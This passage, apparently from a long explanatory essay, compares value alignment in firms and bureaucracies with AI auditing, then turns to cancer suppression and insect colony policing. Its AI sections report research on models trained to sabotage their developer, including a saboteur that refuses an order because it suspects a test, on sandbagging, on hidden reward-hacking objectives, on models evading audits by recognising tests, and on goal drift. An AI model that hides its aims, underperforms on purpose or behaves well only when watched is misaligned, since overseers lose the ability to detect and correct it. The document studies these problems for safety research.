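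Happy employees might agree with any favourable statement about their firm, so Guiso and colleagues controlled for how strongly employees agreed that "This is a physically safe place to work". The correlation remained, though they acknowledge that this does not prove causation. A profitable firm may also find it easier to keep its promises. Perceived integrity is closer to trust than to value matching, since an employee can believe that managers will keep their word even if their goals are quite different from his or her own.

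*Firm culture and performance*, a large survey of varied firms, found that cooperation and coordination were better in firms with more intense cultures. But the sociologist Jesper Sørensen showed in 2002 that while firms with strong cultures had steadier performance than other firms in stable industries, this advantage largely disappeared in volatile ones. His explanation was that strong cultures help firms improve what they already do but make it harder to respond to larger changes.

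Sørensen's result is about how much performance varies, not how good it is on average. He also did not assign cultures to firms at random, so firms with strong cultures may have differed in other ways.

### What experiments add

Random assignment can separate the effect of matching values from the reasons people choose an employer. In an experiment before the 2012 American presidential election, the economists Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong asked students which party they supported, then randomly assigned them to prepare letters for one of the two campaigns. Students assigned to the side they supported did considerably more work than those assigned to the other side. Paying by results mainly increased the output of the mismatched students. This is good evidence that believing in an organisation's aim increases effort, at least in a short, simple task done alone.

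In 2003, Colin Camerer and Weber, who ran the experiment described earlier on slowly growing groups, tested a harder kind of joint work. They created small "firms", each with a manager and an employee who looked at the same 16 photographs of offices. The manager learned which eight photographs to pick out, and in what order, and had to describe them so the employee could find them. The firm earned more the faster it finished. Over many rounds, each pair developed a private shorthand in which a word or two could replace a long description.

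Weber and Camerer then merged pairs of firms, so one manager had to direct employees from both. The employee from the other firm had learned a different shorthand. If the manager's firm called a photograph "the coffee cup" and the other firm called it "three men", the new employee would not recognize the manager's usual name for it.

The merged firms were slower than the separate ones had been. Participants had overestimated how well the merged firms would do, and they blamed the people from the other firm more than the difficulty of the situation. Everyone still wanted to finish quickly, so a difference in aims can't explain the delay. Weber and Camerer created the mergers themselves and observed the same firms before and after, which makes this stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of real merged companies. Real mergers also bring job losses, rivalry and different products, so the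 experiment doesn't show how much differences in vocabulary contribute to a typical merger failure.

Such misplaced blame could turn a coordination problem into a conflict of values. A manager who mistakes confusion for laziness may start to treat a willing colleague as an opponent.

### Control loss in a hierarchy

The economist Oliver Williamson modelled the effect of size in 1967. In his model, a leader's instructions pass down through layers of managers, and each layer carries out only a fraction α of what the layer above intended. The rest is *control loss*. If each manager has s subordinates, a firm with k layers below the leader has s^k workers in the bottom layer, who carry out a share α^k of the leader's intention. Their work is therefore worth as much to the leader as that of

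(αs)^k

workers who did exactly what the leader wanted.

Suppose that α is 0.9, s is 10, and a worker who did exactly what the leader wanted would produce 2. Suppose also that workers earn 1 and managers earn twice as much as the people directly below them.

| Layers below the leader | People in the bottom layer | Share of the intention that survives | Equivalent perfect workers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
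| 1 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 81 | 38 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 729 | 210 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 6,561 | 626 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 59,049 | −6,894 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 531,441 | −187,102 |

With six layers the firm reaches a million people, but only 53 per cent of the leader's intention survives. Each new layer multiplies useful work by nine and the wage bill by about ten. A larger firm therefore still achieves more than a small one despite the control loss, but its size is limited because the added wages eventually exceed the value of the added work. In this example the best size is four layers.

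Williamson attributed some control loss to messages changing as people pass them on, even when those people are honest. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people copied a drawing from one another in a chain until an owl had become a cat. Conflicting aims add to this loss.

If half the loss at each layer comes from differences in aims and half from honest mistakes, matching everyone's values would raise α from 0.9 to 0.95. In a firm of a million workers, the share of the leader's intention that survives would rise from 53 to 74 per cent. The most profitable firm would have nine layers instead of four, and a billion workers instead of 10,000.

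The huge increase depends on α staying at 0.95 however large the firm becomes, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Hanson's claim that more value sharing would make groups only a bit larger. Hanson's objection was that values are harder to keep matched in larger systems. The model also omits the delays described earlier and the limits of the market. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz later showed that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works.

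Real leaders can also bypass the layers by speaking to all their employees at once, or by visiting branches to see what is happening. Walmart employs about two million people, more than the first version of the example could support. The table shows how small losses compound, but it isn't suited to predicting the size of a particular firm.

### How growth dilutes values

Williamson models control loss as a fixed fraction, but growth can also change who works in a firm and what they want. A founder's first recruits are often friends or former colleagues whose values she knows well. If she later spends ten hours interviewing for each post, she can fill at most 200 posts in a 2,000-hour working year. Beyond that, other people have to choose. If each recruit's values correlate at 0.8 with those of the person who chose them, and nothing else makes their values similar, the values of the fourth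 person in the chain after the founder correlate with hers at only 0.8⁴, or 0.41.

Fast growth also leaves less time for newcomers to learn the firm's values and for those who dislike them to leave. Suppose half of all new recruits fit in well, and that 14 per cent of these leave each year, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. These are the rates in the earlier turnover example. If nobody's values change and the firm grows by a fraction g each year, the share of employees who fit poorly settles at

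m = (0.07 + 0.5g) / (0.20 + g)

A firm that replaces staff who leave but doesn't grow will end up with 65 per cent of its staff fitting in well. One that grows by half every year will have only 54 per cent, because new recruits arrive faster than poorly matched staff leave.

The formula does not include the firm's size, so a large firm that stops growing can recover its former level of agreement, while a small one that doubles every year will struggle to keep it. Fast growth also makes training harder. A firm that adds a tenth to its staff each year has ten established employees to teach each additional employee, but a firm that doubles has only one. Weber's laboratory groups likewise kept up high effort only when they grew slowly and newcomers knew the group's history.

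Large firms also divide into units with their own targets. A sales team may promise fast delivery to win an order, while the factory makes large batches to keep costs down. Each team can have strong shared values that conflict with the other's. In the studies that Kristof-Brown and colleagues reviewed, employees' fit with the organisation correlated at .54 with their fit with their immediate group. People who fit in with their team tend to fit in with the organisation, but many fit in with only one.

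Pay can strengthen these local loyalties. As in Holmstrom's teams, when more employees split the firm's profit, each has less reason to work hard. Large firms therefore often pay for results closer to the employee, such as a branch's sales. This gives employees more reason to work hard, but also a reason to improve the branch's figures at the firm's expense.

In 2016 the authorities fined the American bank Wells Fargo $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank's published values emphasised ethics. The employees may not have rejected those values, since someone can believe in honesty and still act dishonestly when their job depends on meeting a target.

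### Does agreement really fall with headcount?

There is little direct evidence that employees' values agree less as a firm grows. One difficulty is that "less agreement" can mean a wider gap between the two most different employees or a wider average gap between employees. Suppose firms of different sizes recruit at random from the same population, in which positions on some value follow a bell curve. The expected gap between the two most different employees is about 3.1 standard deviations in a firm of 10, 5.0 in a firm of 100 and 6.5 in a firm of 1,000. But the average gap between two randomly chosen employees is about 1.1 standard deviations in all three. A larger firm will contain more extreme dissenters even if its typical employees agree as much as those of a small firm.

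The nearest evidence is a 2002 study of manufacturing teams, in which Jason Colquitt, Raymond Noe and Christine Jackson reported that members of larger teams agreed less about how fairly their organisation treated them. But they studied perceptions of fairness, and two people with the same values can perceive their treatment differently. The teams were also far smaller than the firms in Williamson's model.

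Comparing large and small firms at a single point in time would not rule out other explanations, because large firms also tend to be older, operate in more countries and employ a wider range of professions. A better test would measure the same values in many firms every year, and would include new recruits before training and people about to leave. It would also have to track firms that failed or were sold.

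A decline in integrity that seems to come from a firm's growth may come from a change of owners, because many growing firms sell shares to the public. In Guiso and colleagues' 2013 data, employees of listed firms rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of private firms did, after the researchers adjusted for firm size, industry, location and the make-up of the workforce. Guiso and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants a high share price will invest too little in integrity if investors are slow to recognise its value.

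When Greg Smith resigned from the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2012, he made a similar complaint in the *New York Times*, writing that the bank had lost its culture of teamwork and integrity. He later seemed to blame its change from a partnership to a listed company. Goldman Sachs disputed his account, and its employees still rated it highly enough to put it among the 100 best American companies to work for.

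Listing did not seem to lower integrity at firms that had received venture capital, which is early investment in return for a share of the business. But firms with a large shareholder scored lower on integrity, so having one does not explain why venture-backed firms did better.

### Large organisations with strong cultures

Some very large organisations do seem to keep their members' values aligned, but studying only those organisations may not show how they do it. Suppose 1,000 small firms all have strong cultures, and each has a 30 per cent chance of keeping its culture every time it grows tenfold. After three expansions, about 27 will still have it. A writer who interviewed only those 27 would find that they all had rituals, mission statements and inspiring founders, but the other 973 might have had them too.

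*In Search of Excellence* (1982), the best-known book on strong cultures, has a related problem. The management consultants Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman picked 43 successful American companies and credited much of their success to shared values. Two years later, *BusinessWeek* reported that at least 14 of them were in difficulty. Because Peters and Waterman started with firms that were doing well, they could not show how many others had strong cultures and failed. Guiso and colleagues' data have a milder form of this problem, since the firms had applied for a place on a list of the best employers, and those with unhappy staff probably applied less often.

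Selection and training also make a difference. In a study published in 1991, Jennifer Chatman followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted faster. Those who went through more intensive socialisation, such as spending time with a mentor and attending the firm's social events, later matched the firm's values better. Those who matched best were more satisfied and stayed longer.

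Chatman measured recruits' values when they arrived and again later, so she could distinguish the values they already held from changes after they joined. This is more informative than a single survey, but she did not assign mentors at random, and recruits who already liked the firm may have sought out more of its events. Her results suggest that selection, socialisation and departures all help keep values aligned in large firms. However, she studied only one profession, whose members had similar education and jobs, which makes agreement easier.

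The United States Forest Service combined these methods on a larger scale. In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman asked how rangers in remote districts made decisions that headquarters would approve of, despite pressure from local ranchers and loggers. The service recruited mainly from forestry schools, promoted from within and moved rangers often, so that they would identify with the service rather than with one district. Kaufman thought that rangers adopted the service's goals as their own.

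The service also gave rangers detailed manuals, made them keep diaries of how they spent their working days and sent inspectors to check on them. A ranger who privately disagreed with headquarters would often have made the same decision as one who shared its values.

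## How can a large system tell which members' values have diverged?

Forest Service inspectors could see what a ranger had decided but had to infer why. Suppose two rangers each refuse to let a rancher graze more cattle than the rules allow. One wants to protect the meadow, while the other wants a promotion and expects an inspection. They will make the same decision whenever protecting the meadow also pleases the inspector.

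AI auditors have the same difficulty. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes inferring a language model's objectives from its behaviour as fundamentally ambiguous, because different objectives can explain the same behaviour. Its method therefore assigns probabilities to a range of objectives instead of giving a single best guess.

The rule for learning from evidence explains the difficulty. Call a member sound if its values match the rest of the system's. Then

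odds of divergence after an act = odds before × (chance that a divergent member would do it ÷ chance that a sound member would do it)

If both kinds of ranger would refuse the rancher, the fraction is 1, and an inspector learns nothing from a thousand refusals. A useful test needs a situation where the two would act differently, such as one where the ranger believes nobody will inspect the meadow.

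### Why divergent members imitate the rest

A divergent member usually has a reason to behave like everyone else. Suppose a clerk secretly favours a rival firm, and keeping her job is worth 100 to her. Each time she helps the rival she gains g, but with probability d her employer finds out and dismisses her. She helps only if

g > 100d

If d is 0.5, she ignores any opportunity worth less than 50. If the employer watches her more closely and d rises to 0.9, she waits for one worth more than 90. Closer supervision prevents small betrayals, and a clerk who never gets a big enough opportunity may do honest work for her whole career. But her employer loses the evidence about her values that small betrayals would have provided.

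An AI model trained to be disloyal has already reasoned this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic, the company that makes it. In one test, an employee without the necessary authority ordered a saboteur to release another model to outsiders. The saboteur reasoned that if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, as a loyal model would have done, so an auditor who saw only the refusal could not have told the two apart.

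### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate test gives mostly false alarms when divergence is rare. With the 1 in 10,000 chance of divergence used earlier, a system of a million members has 100 divergent ones. Suppose a test catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900. It flags 99 divergent members and 9,999 sound ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged members are divergent.

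A second, equally accurate test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table shows what happens if the system gives each new test only to members who failed all the earlier ones.

| Tests failed | Divergent members flagged | Sound members flagged | Share of flagged members who are divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

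Each failed test multiplies the odds that a member is divergent by 99, because a divergent member is 99 times as likely to fail as a sound one. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so it takes two failures to bring them close to even. If a tenth of the members were divergent, 92 per cent of those who failed a single test would be divergent. The test is therefore much more useful in a group with many divergent members than in one with very few.

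Repeated testing works much less well if the tests share a weakness. Suppose 0.5 per cent of sound members have a harmless oddity, such as an unusual way of writing, that every test wrongly flags as divergence. The first test still flags 1 per cent of sound members, but about 5,000 sound members now fail the second test as well, and only 2 per cent of those who fail both are divergent. Further tests cannot raise that share, because the same 5,000 members will fail every time.

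Tests can also share a blind spot that lets divergent members through. If 20 of the 100 divergent members can recognise a test and always behave well during one, no number of tests will catch them. Once the system removes the members who fail, nearly all the remaining divergent members will be good at passing tests. Treutlein and colleagues warn that AI models might likewise avoid detection by behaving well whenever they notice an audit.

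### Looking inside a model

Unlike the Forest Service, an AI developer can test one saved model in thousands of invented situations, as Shulman suggested for brain emulations, and can examine the model's internal numbers while it runs. The developer can therefore inspect the model's values in principle, though nobody yet knows how to read them directly.

Researchers are trying to make those numbers readable. A 2026 article on Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the inner workings of language models, describes *natural language autoencoders*. One copy of a model turns a set of its internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the original information. But a person may still misread the description, because copies trained together can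 develop a private code, as programs did in the card game Hanabi.

### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

Researchers test their methods with auditing games, in which one group secretly gives a model an unwanted trait and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend. Four teams of people investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it.

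Such games take a lot of expert time, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the same game many times. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal workings. It succeeded in 13 per cent of runs, often failing because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When another process combined the findings of many investigators run in parallel, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If investigators failed independently of one another, at least one in a group of four would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The larger group may have done no better than that because its members had similar wrong ideas, or because the process that combined their findings missed correct ones.

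Anthropic found that winning this game required searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings, neither of which an outside auditor with only a chat window could have done. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the investigator, so the success rates may not apply to other models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a wider range of targets. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator wrote 25,000 tokens while examining a model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs and about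 290 million tokens.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the target model. It succeeded in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as ordinary text. One target was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed particular laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 15 of 16 with the tool.

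The success rate depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger training against confessing. Real divergence could be harder still to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow, deliberate training, which may leave clearer traces.

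Extra tools sometimes made the investigator worse. Honesty steering adds a pattern to a model's internal numbers that should make it more honest. Steered models often produced false confessions, which sent the investigator after false leads, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Later that year, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported a better version of the method that raised the discovery rate from 42–44 per cent to 83–91 per cent, but only on models that had learned from documents. A poor result can therefore come from a badly made tool as well as from a well-hidden behaviour.

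Researchers also need to check that a model has the behaviour they tried to plant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench before testing a new method for finding hidden behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all of them. An auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

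### Can auditors clear the innocent?

Every target in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would have wrongly flagged a model without one. The screening calculation depends heavily on this false-positive rate. Two other studies included harmless models and got opposite results.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by the UK AI Security Institute looked for *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is a hidden behaviour but not necessarily a difference in values. Two of the five models sandbagged. To fool the auditors, the people who prepared the models gave two of the three harmless ones odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

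Treutlein and colleagues gave one researcher five models to examine, three of which were saboteurs. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors. An automated tool first produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and tasks for the researcher to use.

| Audit | Problem models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 160 hours |
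| Sandbagging, after second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 240 hours in total |
| Open sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 hours |

The auditors in the sandbagging game did worse in both phases than tossing a coin for each model would have done on average. At the end of the first phase, they were confident that only one model was safe to release, and it was one of the two sandbaggers. Their mistakes resemble the shared weakness in the screening calculation, because the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious under several methods at once.

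In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on that test. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. They concluded that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. When a treatment takes few resources and does little harm, a system can give it to every member without finding out which ones need it.

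The sabotage audit is more encouraging, but it included only two harmless models, too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the false-alarm rate were 78 per cent, an auditor would have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing both. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, auditors would have to clear about 300 harmless models without a mistake.

The researcher's judgement was also essential. The automated tool's overall reports and average scores clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but these were hard to pick out among thousands of others, many of which showed less serious misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

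Audit scores can also change when the model being audited has not. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, an automated tool of the kind used in the sabotage audit. One model, the auditor, invents a situation, the target model responds, and other models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related test. Giving the auditor only a summary of that test produced most of the same increase. In another pair, giving the auditor a real program to use as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. A system that compares scores from different auditors could therefore mistake a difference between audits for a difference between members.

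### Can copies recognise each other's values?

In a system of AI copies, the members could check one another. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested part of this idea. One instance of a model described how a particular value might appear in a relationship, such as one based on sharing, authority or trade. Another instance of the same model tried to identify the value from the description.

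Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models generally did well. They had the most trouble with self-enhancement values, such as personal power and success, especially in relationships based on sharing. This weakness matters because a group that shares everything has particular reason to notice a member that puts its own interests first.

The task was also easier than finding a divergent member, because the first instance was trying to make the value clear. A copy that wanted to hide its values would write something else, and it would know a good deal about how its examiner was likely to read the text, because the examiner would have the same weights.

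### The case for cheap preservation

A system that could prevent its members' values from diverging would have less need to detect divergence. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman co-wrote, argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years or longer. The argument assumes only that AGI exists. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, but Forethought expects that they could probably solve the version of this problem that preserving values requires, given enough time and investment.

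The argument begins with the premise that digital copying is exact. People pass on their values imperfectly, and writing preserves only part of what an author thought, but a stored AI mind could still make detailed judgements about new situations. A system could store many copies in different places and repair damaged ones, so destroying them all would take a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack.

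Voting can correct small errors. If each of three copies has an independent chance e of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3e²(1 − e) + e³

When e is 1 per cent, this is 0.03 per cent. The error falls quickly as more copies vote, but it falls much less if some of their errors share a cause. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that a tenth of each copy's errors affect all the copies at once.

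| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority, independent errors | Chance of a wrong majority, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

Correcting errors during long calculations is also practical, because the number of times a computer must repeat each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the repetitions needed per step.

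Exact copying also makes some changes easy to find. A computer can reduce a model's weights to a short string of digits that will almost certainly change if any weight does. An operator could compare these strings across a million copies and find every altered copy with practically no false alarms.

Hanson doubted that anyone could neatly separate a mind's values from the rest of it, and Forethought accepts that he may be right. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and carries out its instructions correctly, but an AI could still change its goals through learning. If its values consist of many habits and patterns of thought, as human values seem to, new experience could alter them without any computing error.

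Forethought proposes several safeguards against drift in members' values. A system could frequently reset its members to a tested state, or have members with little experience supervise those with more. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI and ask what they think. Explaining the situation to the copies could influence their answers, so Forethought suggests briefing them in different ways and letting them discuss it. The essay concludes that a system could probably eliminate nearly all internal drift if it chose to.

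But the voting argument requires errors to be independent. Exact copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among three of them may be no more reliable than one copy. Forethought therefore recommends a vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds. Those differences make errors more independent, but they may also let the members' values diverge.

### When behaviour changes but the weights do not

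An AI agent's behaviour depends on its weights and also on its context, which consists of its instructions and what it has read and done so far. An agent can gradually depart from the goal it was given, which researchers call *goal drift*. This can happen without any change to its weights, so comparing copies' weights would not detect it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments in a simulation. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The model then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct order to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of its budget that the model invested as instructed. A model whose share fell from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

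All four models drifted to some degree. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when they were simply instructed to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when instructed to minimise emissions. More emphatic instructions significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models resisted the same pressure much better, but they could pick up drift from another agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to late 2025. All except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and were given the record of its past decisions in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong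 direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so throughout the study's other tests of this kind.

If agents in a large system take over each other's unfinished work, one agent's drift could spread to others that would have resisted it on their own. However, the size of the effect varied a lot between an investment simulation and one set in a hospital emergency room.

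An agent can drift from its goal without its values changing. Arike and colleagues measured only behaviour and made no claim about what the agents wanted. In some of Menon and colleagues' tests, models identified the right goal and bought suitable new shares but did not sell the unsuitable ones they already held. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when told explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve it. An observer who mistook every such failure for a change in values would reset or remove agents that needed clearer instructions.

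Further training changes the weights of every copy that learns, so comparing weights will show that the copies differ, but not whether their aims do. A little training can change how a model behaves. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a hidden behaviour into half of the models in AuditBench with one pass through 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary.

A developer who runs a million copies of one saved model can audit its weights once, although the copies may still drift as their contexts change. If each copy then trains on its own work, the developer has a million different models to audit. At the sabotage audit's rate of two hours for five models, that would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of one person's full-time work. At the sandbagging audit's rate, it would take 24,000 years. AI auditors could do much of the reading, but in the sabotage audit the automated tool would have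 missed two of the three sabotaging models without a person's help.

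## What do bodies, insect colonies and states pay to suppress divergence?

The two centuries of work in the last example cover only the watching. *Policing* is action by some members of a system that stops others from serving their own ends in ways that harm the system. It has other drawbacks. The system loses sound members it removes by mistake, other members may give up useful behaviour because it looks suspicious, and the watchers need powers they can misuse.

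Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each produce 100 a year, and ten of them each steal 2,000. Checks that cost 5 per employee catch nine of the thieves, which saves 18,000. The firm also wrongly dismisses ten honest people, and replacing each one costs 150. So far it is 11,500 better off. But the checks may make everyone else more cautious about signing for an unusual order or helping another department. An 11.5 per cent fall in output would cancel the gain.

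The firm saves money by stopping nine people from stealing, but nearly all 1,000 people show less initiative, so even a small change in ordinary behaviour can matter more than the thefts. The firm also has to trust its inspectors, because one who can open every account could steal more than all the thieves together.

### Mice with overactive p53

Some of the best measurements of this trade-off come from animal bodies. Mice have their own version of the TP53 gene that helps protect elephants from cancer. The mouse version, called p53, can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it kill itself.

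Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2002) accidentally produced the strain of mice described in *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes*. They had meant to make a small change to the p53 gene, but in one cell the procedure deleted more than half of the gene's segments. Mice with one normal copy of the gene and one of the remaining fragments had unusually active p53.

| Mice | Developed tumours | Median lifespan | Longest lifespan |
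|---|---|---|---|
| One normal copy, the other missing | Over 80% | – | – |
| Two normal copies | Over 45% | 118 weeks | 164 weeks |
| One normal copy and one fragment | 6% | 96 weeks | 136 weeks |

Only 2 of the 35 mice with the fragment had tumours, and neither tumour was life-threatening. Yet their median lifespan was about 19 per cent shorter than that of normal mice. (The paper says 23 per cent, which does not match its own medians.)

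The mutants looked normal for their first year. By 18 months nearly all of them had lost weight and developed a hunched spine. At about two years, the main thigh muscle of normal males weighed almost 2.5 times as much as that of mutant males. The old mutants had thin bones and slow-healing wounds, and many died from a standard dose of anaesthetic.

Tyner and colleagues think the problem lies in stem cells, which divide to replace worn-out tissue. If overactive p53 stops too many of them from dividing, organs shrink and the body recovers poorly from injury. In a test that fits this explanation, the researchers gave mice a drug that kills blood-forming cells. Eleven days later, old mutants had replaced fewer white blood cells than normal mice of the same age, while young mutants had recovered as well as young normal mice. A cell dividing to heal a wound does much the same thing as one starting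 a tumour, so strong suppression of tumours can also prevent the cell division needed for healing.

The cause is in some doubt because the deletion extended past a neighbouring gene and the researchers could not find the shortened protein in the animals' tissues. But mice that had the fragment and no normal p53 still got cancer, so the protection depended on p53. How badly the strain ages is also uncertain. *Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow* shows two mice of the same strain from another laboratory, one of them 20 months old, with plenty of fat and no hunched spine.

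### Extra protection that does not shorten life

Later experiments found that mice could have more protection against cancer without ageing early. *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* (Carrasco-Garcia, Moreno and colleagues, 2017) reviews several strains. A second strain with permanently overactive p53 also had fewer tumours and a shorter life. But mice with an extra complete copy of p53, under its normal controls, had fewer tumours and lived as long as ordinary mice, as did mice with less of a protein that inhibits p53.

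One strain of mice even lived longer than normal. It had an extra copy of both p53 and Ink4/Arf, a group of genes that includes an activator of p53. According to LabOnline's *Arf, Arf for super-p53*, its median lifespan was 16 per cent longer. The mice still outlived normal ones when the researchers left out every animal that had died of cancer, so the extra genes must have slowed other kinds of damage too.

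The timing of the response seems to explain the difference. *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* points out that an extra normal copy of p53 increases a cell's ability to repair its DNA only when repair is needed, whereas the overactive version works constantly. So a body can suppress more cancer with little harm to itself if it can detect which cells are damaged.

But lifespan may not reflect every drawback. In *Anti-aging activity of the Ink4/Arf locus* (2009), mice with two extra copies of Ink4/Arf lived longer, but the males produced no sperm, so the variant could not spread through males in the wild. Laboratory mice also have plenty of food and few injuries, which may hide the harm from slower healing.

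### When the immune system attacks the body

The immune system has to distinguish the body's healthy cells from infected or cancerous ones, and it sometimes misses diseased cells or attacks healthy ones. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin. Autoimmune diseases like this are common. In 2023 Nathalie Conrad and co-authors examined the medical records of 22 million people in Britain and found that about one in ten had at least one of 19 autoimmune disorders.

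Those figures don't show how many of the cases result from defence against cancer, because the immune system mostly fights infection. Better evidence comes from drugs that release the natural brakes on immune cells so that they attack tumours more strongly. In 2015 James Larkin and co-authors reported randomly assigning 945 people with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, to one or both of two such drugs.

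| Treatment | Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | Severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 2.9 months | 27% |
| Nivolumab | 6.9 months | 16% |
| Both | 11.5 months | 55% |

Adding ipilimumab to nivolumab delayed the growth of patients' cancer, but more than tripled the share of patients with severe side effects, many of which came from immune attacks on healthy organs. Nivolumab alone delayed growth for longer than ipilimumab alone and caused severe side effects in fewer patients. As with p53, the damage depends on how a treatment strengthens the body's defences as well as on how much.

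A system can tolerate more mistaken removals when losing a sound member does less harm. The screening test described earlier flagged 101 sound members for every divergent one. Removing every member it flags makes sense only if a divergent member does more than 101 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. A body can easily meet that condition in its skin, because it replaces skin cells all the time and a single cancer can kill it. It replaces insulin-producing cells much less readily, so the same error rate there could be disastrous.

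Immune cells can also turn cancerous. In Tyner's normal mice, 18 of the 27 tumours were lymphomas, cancers of immune cells called lymphocytes.

### Policing in bee and wasp colonies

Worker bees, like some of the worker ants described earlier, can lay eggs that develop into males. Other workers often eat these eggs, which Hamilton's rule helps explain.

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is always 1/4, but her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If k males fathered equal shares of the workers, it is on average

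1/8 + 1/(4k)

A honeybee worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to her brothers. Her average relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375 if the queen mated once, 0.25 if twice and 0.15 if ten times. Honeybee queens typically mate with more than ten males, so a worker passes on more of her genes when brothers replace her sisters' sons, and more still when her own sons do. Each worker therefore benefits from laying eggs and from stopping the others from doing so.

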